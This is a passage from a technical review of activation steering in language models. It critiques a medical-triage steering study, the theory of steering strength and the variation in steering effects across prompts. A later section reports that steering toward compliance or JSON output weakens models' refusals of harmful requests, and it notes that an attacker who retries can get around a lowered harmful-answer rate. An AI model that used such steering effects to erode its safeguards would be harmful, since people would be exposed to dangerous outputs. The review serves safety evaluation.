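The model judges are not very reliable, though they are about as reliable as individual people. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that when five people rated some of AxBench's answers, their scores correlated at 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the model judge's. In Castillo and colleagues' check on 150 answers, the correlation between people and the judge was 0.62 for the concept, 0.43 for fluency and 0.30 for following the instruction. The judge was also stricter than people about fluency. People gave an average of 1.5 points to answers that the judge gave 1 point, so Mancelle-3B's text may read better than its score of 0.97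 suggests.

AxBench also chooses the best steering strength for each concept before scoring, which a company running a steered model for the public may not be able to do. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) therefore fixes the settings in advance, then checks whether the steering works, whether the model keeps its other abilities, and whether both still hold under stress.

Steering also includes removing concepts. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) confirms that prompting and finetuning beat steering at adding concepts, but reports that both fail at removing them. The ranking in AxBench is therefore weak evidence of how well methods suppress concepts. Guide Labs' test on 72 concepts also covers only strengthening concepts, although Plant and Guo considered suppression more useful.

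## Why changing a concept may not control behaviour

A steered answer can score well on a benchmark by mentioning the right topic, but many uses require the model to reach a different decision. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could change decisions in medical triage, the task of identifying patients who need urgent attention. They gave two language models 400 short cases and tried to correct each model's answers on the dangerous cases it had missed.

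### The triage test

A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of these contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or a risk of suicide. The other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 12 of these contained a hazard. Three physicians labelled every case. The models answered in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "urgent care".

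Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model tuned to follow instructions, detected 65. Basu and colleagues then tried four methods of correction:

- **Concept overwriting (Steerling-8B).** For each case, they chose the 20 known concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards, usually of the same kind. They replaced those activations with a fixed value at every position. As a control, they did the same with random concepts.
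- **Autoencoder features (Qwen).** They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and set the 20 features most closely associated with hazards to their average level in detected cases.
- **Activation patching (Qwen).** They subtracted the average hidden state for missed hazards from the average for detected ones and added the resulting direction at layer 22.
- **Separator vector (Qwen).** They added a direction of the same kind at layer 23, where a probe had best distinguished hazards from harmless cases.

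The table shows the main results. The figures for Steerling-8B cover only the cases written by the physician.

| Intervention | Model | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high level seen in detected cases | Steerling-8B | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
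| Autoencoder features | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | Qwen | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Setting the hazard concepts to 0 worked better than setting them to any other fixed value, but it still raised the number of hazards that Steerling-8B missed from 85 to 93. Setting random concepts to 0 raised it to 88, and the difference between 93 and 88 was well within chance. The separator vector reduced the number of hazards that Qwen missed from 79 to 64.

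### How much the test establishes

Steerling-8B showed little correct behaviour for steering to strengthen. It flagged 35% of the hazards but also 30% of the harmless cases, so its answers had a correlation of 0.044 with the physicians' labels, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Basu and colleagues used the released base model, which was not trained to follow instructions like those in the triage prompt.

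The edits may have produced a new set of near-random answers. If the model had flagged the same share of hazards at random, a second attempt would catch about 30 of the 85 hazards it had missed and miss about 30 of the 47 it had caught. Editing random concepts came close to these numbers. Rerunning the unedited model with a different random seed would have shown how many answers change by chance, but the study did not include this control.

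The software may also explain why editing hazard concepts and editing random concepts had similar effects. In the code Guide Labs released with the model, overwriting any known concept also drops the remainder from the prediction. If the version used in this study did the same, every edit included that large change, whichever concepts it targeted. The study also did not test Guide Labs' main steering method, which adds concept directions in earlier layers.

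The claim that a model contains the right answer but fails to use it rests entirely on results from Qwen. A probe of Qwen's hidden states distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues compare this with Qwen's detection rate of 45% and report a gap of 53 percentage points, but AUC and detection rate measure different things. The probe classified 96% of all 400 cases correctly, while Qwen's answers were correct in 70%.

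The probe may also have relied on cues that are easier to detect than medical danger, such as where a case came from. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that recognised only the source would have an AUC of about 83%. The probe's AUC was already 96% at the first layer, where the network has done little processing, so vocabulary and style may account for much of its success.

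Many correct answers were counted as misses because the program scored them by searching for a list of phrases. The prompt addressed a care coordinator, so "contact the patient's healthcare provider" was a sensible reply, but the program looked for phrases like "call your doctor". Another 21 hazards concerned privacy, and a good answer to those need not mention a doctor. A better list raised Qwen's measured detection rate to 73%, so about half of its 79 misses were correct answers. For some of the 19 "fixed" hazards, steering may therefore have changed only the wording of the answer. Basu and colleagues also don't report how many harmless cases the steered Qwen flagged, so the separator vector may have made it recommend urgent care more often for everyone.

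The autoencoder result is the weakest of the four pieces of evidence. Basu and colleagues trained 16,384 features on only 62,662 tokens. An average token activated 1,455 features, compared with 80 to 320 in the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained. Putting an imperfect reconstruction back into the network would normally change at least a few answers. Basu and colleagues found exactly zero change, even for random features, which may point to a fault in the intervention.

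Part of the conclusion still holds. Overwriting the concepts that best distinguished detected hazards from missed ones did not selectively improve Steerling-8B. In Qwen, the separator vector had an effect that random directions did not. At a strength of 5, it produced a net gain of 10 cases, while random directions produced a net loss of 6. But it left most misses uncorrected, even though Basu and colleagues tested it on the same cases they had used to compute it. They suggest using the probe to flag doubtful cases for a person to review, which would not require steering. The probe would first need to be tested on cases from a single source.

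### Decisions made before the concept layer

Steerling-8B's concept layer comes after all 32 layers of the network. Those layers have already combined the facts of the case, so an active concept shows what the model is about to express but not how it reached that point.

Suppose a message mentions a new penicillin prescription and, three sentences later, a childhood rash. A middle layer might connect the two, and later layers might turn the connection into a warning. Setting an allergy concept to zero in the concept layer would make words about allergies less likely but leave the connection in place. Raising the concept would add such words to an answer without creating a connection the model had missed.

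The triage study contains some evidence of this order of events in Qwen. Basu and colleagues applied the output head to the hidden state at every layer, just before the answer began, and recorded the ranks of words such as "911" and "emergency". Even for hazards that Qwen went on to detect, the average rank of these words at the last layer was 13,380 out of 152,064 tokens, which is not surprising, since few answers begin with "911". But the gap in rank between detected and missed hazards grew from 0.28 standard deviations at the first layer to 1.39 at layer 22. The hidden states therefore already differed according to whether Qwen would detect the hazard, while these words still ranked low.

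Adding a concept's direction in earlier layers could affect the decision, but the direction may not represent the same concept there.

### Topics instead of dispositions

A triage assistant needs a disposition to recommend urgent care when the facts call for it, but Steerling-8B's known concepts are mostly topics. The concept library covers general text, and medicine makes up only about 8% of it, although Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical.

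The activations in the study suggest that the model represented the topic about equally strongly whether or not it recommended action. The concepts chosen for editing had an average activation of 0.053 in detected hazards and 0.051 in missed ones, both about 400 times the average over all known concepts. Strengthening these concepts further would not determine what the model recommends.

The results for different kinds of hazard only partly fit this explanation. Steerling-8B detected 7 of 9 paediatric emergencies but none of the 10 hazards in medication reconciliation, where the danger depends on how a patient's medicines combine. But it also missed all four overdoses in children, which should be easy to recognise by topic.

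Some of the unknown concepts may correspond to dispositions. An analyst would have to find such a concept and test what it does before using it, as with an autoencoder feature.

### Concepts that do not respond

About a third of the concepts tested after the first training stage stayed inactive under steering, which makes audit results harder to interpret. If an auditor strengthens "Risk and Danger" and the model's financial advice stays the same, the concept may have no effect on the advice, or steering may not have activated it. Checking the concept's activation during the test would help distinguish these cases.

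The later training with steering probably reduced the problem, but Guide Labs does not report how many concepts still fail to respond. Inactive concepts cannot explain the triage result, because overwriting sets a concept's activation directly, whether or not the model would have activated it.

### Other routes to the same answer

Even if a concept responds, other variables may carry the same information. In Steerling-8B, these include the unknown concepts, the remainder and any known concepts with leakage. Ordinary models have similar redundancy. In GPT-2, for example, backup heads compensate when researchers remove the main ones.

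Basu and colleagues argue that the known concepts contribute almost nothing, because 99.92% of their activations were below 0.01. But the concept layer keeps at most 32 of the 33,732 known concepts (0.09%) for each token, so almost all activations should be close to zero even if the few remaining ones determine the answer.

The high coverage that Guide Labs reports also doesn't show whether editing the known concepts could change a triage answer, because it includes the unknown concepts, which the triage study didn't edit. A more informative measure would be, for example, the known concepts' share of the lead that "call" has over "reassure".

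### Too much strength

The obvious remedy for a weak effect is to steer harder. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* shows mathematically why this works only up to a point. It analyses a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, with a steering direction computed as a difference in means. For each token z, let M(z) be the average logarithm of its probability after texts with the concept, minus the same average after texts without it. If p(z) is the token's original probability, steering with strength α changes it to:

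new probability of z = p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(w) · e^(αM(w))

The sum is over every token w in the vocabulary. A token's probability rises while its M is above the average M across tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering raises that average, so a token's probability can rise at first and then fall. The table shows this for three invented tokens and the concept of danger.

| Token | M | No steering | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
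|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 90.0% | 42.6% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| risky | 2 | 9.0% | 31.5% | 13.8% | 2.2% |
| deadly | 4 | 1.0% | 25.9% | 83.7% | 97.8% |

At a steering strength of 1, the model can still produce any of the three words. At 3, it writes "deadly" almost every time. It writes "risky" less often than it does without steering, even though that word also expresses the concept.

The theory also predicts that weak steering raises the model's loss on ordinary text by about ½α² times the variance of M, averaged over contexts, so doubling the strength quadruples the increase. The paper concludes that steering always makes overall performance worse, but this assumes that the model had learned its data perfectly and so had no room to improve. Even under that assumption, steering could help with a particular task.

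Real models rescale their hidden states, so at extreme strengths the added direction outweighs everything else and the output no longer depends on the prompt. A triage assistant steered that strongly would give every patient the same answer.

Experiments on 11 language models and 12 concepts mostly agreed with the theory. As steering strength increased, the probabilities of many tokens rose and then fell. Loss on a million tokens of web text rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off. How often the concept appeared usually followed an S-shaped curve, except where the text became mostly punctuation. The paper recommends first finding the strength at which the text breaks down, then choosing a lower strength that makes the concept appear most often while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit.

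### Different effects on different prompts

In the theory, the steering strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt, so the same strength can be too weak for one question and too strong for another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of this variation cannot be predicted from the directions involved.

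Their hypothesis keeps the idea that concepts are directions but drops the assumption that unrelated concepts can be kept at right angles. It describes steering on a single prompt as follows:

1. Take the hidden state for the prompt, and the hidden state for the same prompt with an instruction to express the concept. The line from the first to the second is the axis of an imaginary cylinder.
2. Split the steering direction into a part along the axis and a part at right angles to it. The first part moves the hidden state towards the concept.
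3. The sideways part affects how easily the concept appears. If it points into a *sensitive sector*, the concept appears at a lower strength. If it points elsewhere, competing concepts delay or suppress the one the user wants.

An analyst can estimate the size of the sideways part but cannot tell from the axis and the steering direction which sectors are sensitive, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis. Suppose three concepts have the two-dimensional directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A change of (0.6, 0.8) could be one unit of the third concept, or 0.6 units of the first and 0.8 of the second. The same sideways push could then strengthen the chosen concept in one case and a competing concept in the other.

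Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B with 100 concepts. In the Gemma results they show, shrinking the sideways part meant a concept needed more strength to appear, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. They then compared pairs of prompts to see whether those with similar axes needed similar strengths, as they should if the axis determined the outcome. The correlation was −0.034, effectively zero.

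This fits the hypothesis without proving it. A language model judged when each concept first appeared, and errors in those judgements would weaken any correlation. Some other property of a prompt might also predict the outcome better than its axis does.

Steering can still be useful across prompts despite this variation. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that directions optimised on one example can change whether a model refuses or invents false information across many inputs. Gao and colleagues also accept that the overall tendency is measurable. A developer may therefore be able to predict steering's average effect without knowing its effect on any particular answer.

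### Side effects on safety

Steering towards a harmless goal can weaken a model's safeguards. *Steering Externalities* (2026) steered several models towards complying with requests and, separately, towards answering in JSON, a data format. Both kinds of steering made every model tested less likely to refuse harmful requests, though steering towards JSON had a smaller effect. The compliance direction was not specific to harmless requests, so it also suppressed refusals of harmful ones.

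*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) links such effects to an overlap between steering directions and the direction associated with refusal. An apparent solution is to remove the overlap. With v for the steering direction and r for a refusal direction of length 1:

corrected direction = v − (v · r) r

If v is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the corrected direction is (0, 4), which no longer changes the refusal value directly. But *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites earlier work in which this correction did not fully restore safety, so r does not account for all of the harm. The paper instead uses optimisation to find a direction whose removal preserves the model's safety and the intended effect of steering.

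Steering can also reduce a model's general ability. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* cites a 2024 study by Stickland and colleagues in which strong steering sometimes reduced performance about as much as halving pretraining compute. Anyone who steers a model therefore has to retest its refusals and general abilities, even if the concept is unrelated to them. Guide Labs' steering benchmark doesn't measure refusals or general abilities.

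### Three grades of control

Making a topic appear is the easiest kind of control. Nguyen reports a test of Steerling-8B on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 out of 2, but quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. This is good evidence that steering can introduce topics, but not that it improves the model's decisions about them.

Showing that steering lowers the rate of a behaviour is harder, because it requires comparing the result with the unsteered model, running a control such as steering random concepts, and counting the good answers lost. Guide Labs makes such a claim, reporting that harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. A lower rate may offer little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 29% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 82% of the time, slightly more than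 the 80% chance for a single attempt on the unsteered model.

None of these results comes close to guaranteeing that a behaviour will never occur. If a steered model gave no harmful answers to 300 randomly chosen test prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still plausibly be as high as 1%. That estimate applies only to prompts like the ones in the test, and an attacker would look for different ones.

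The exact arithmetic of the concept layer does not guarantee control over behaviour either. Lowering a token's logit makes the token less likely but not impossible. Even blocking the token completely would leave the model other ways to express the same idea. In the conclusion of its technical report, Guide Labs promises only that users can verify an edit's immediate effect on the logits.
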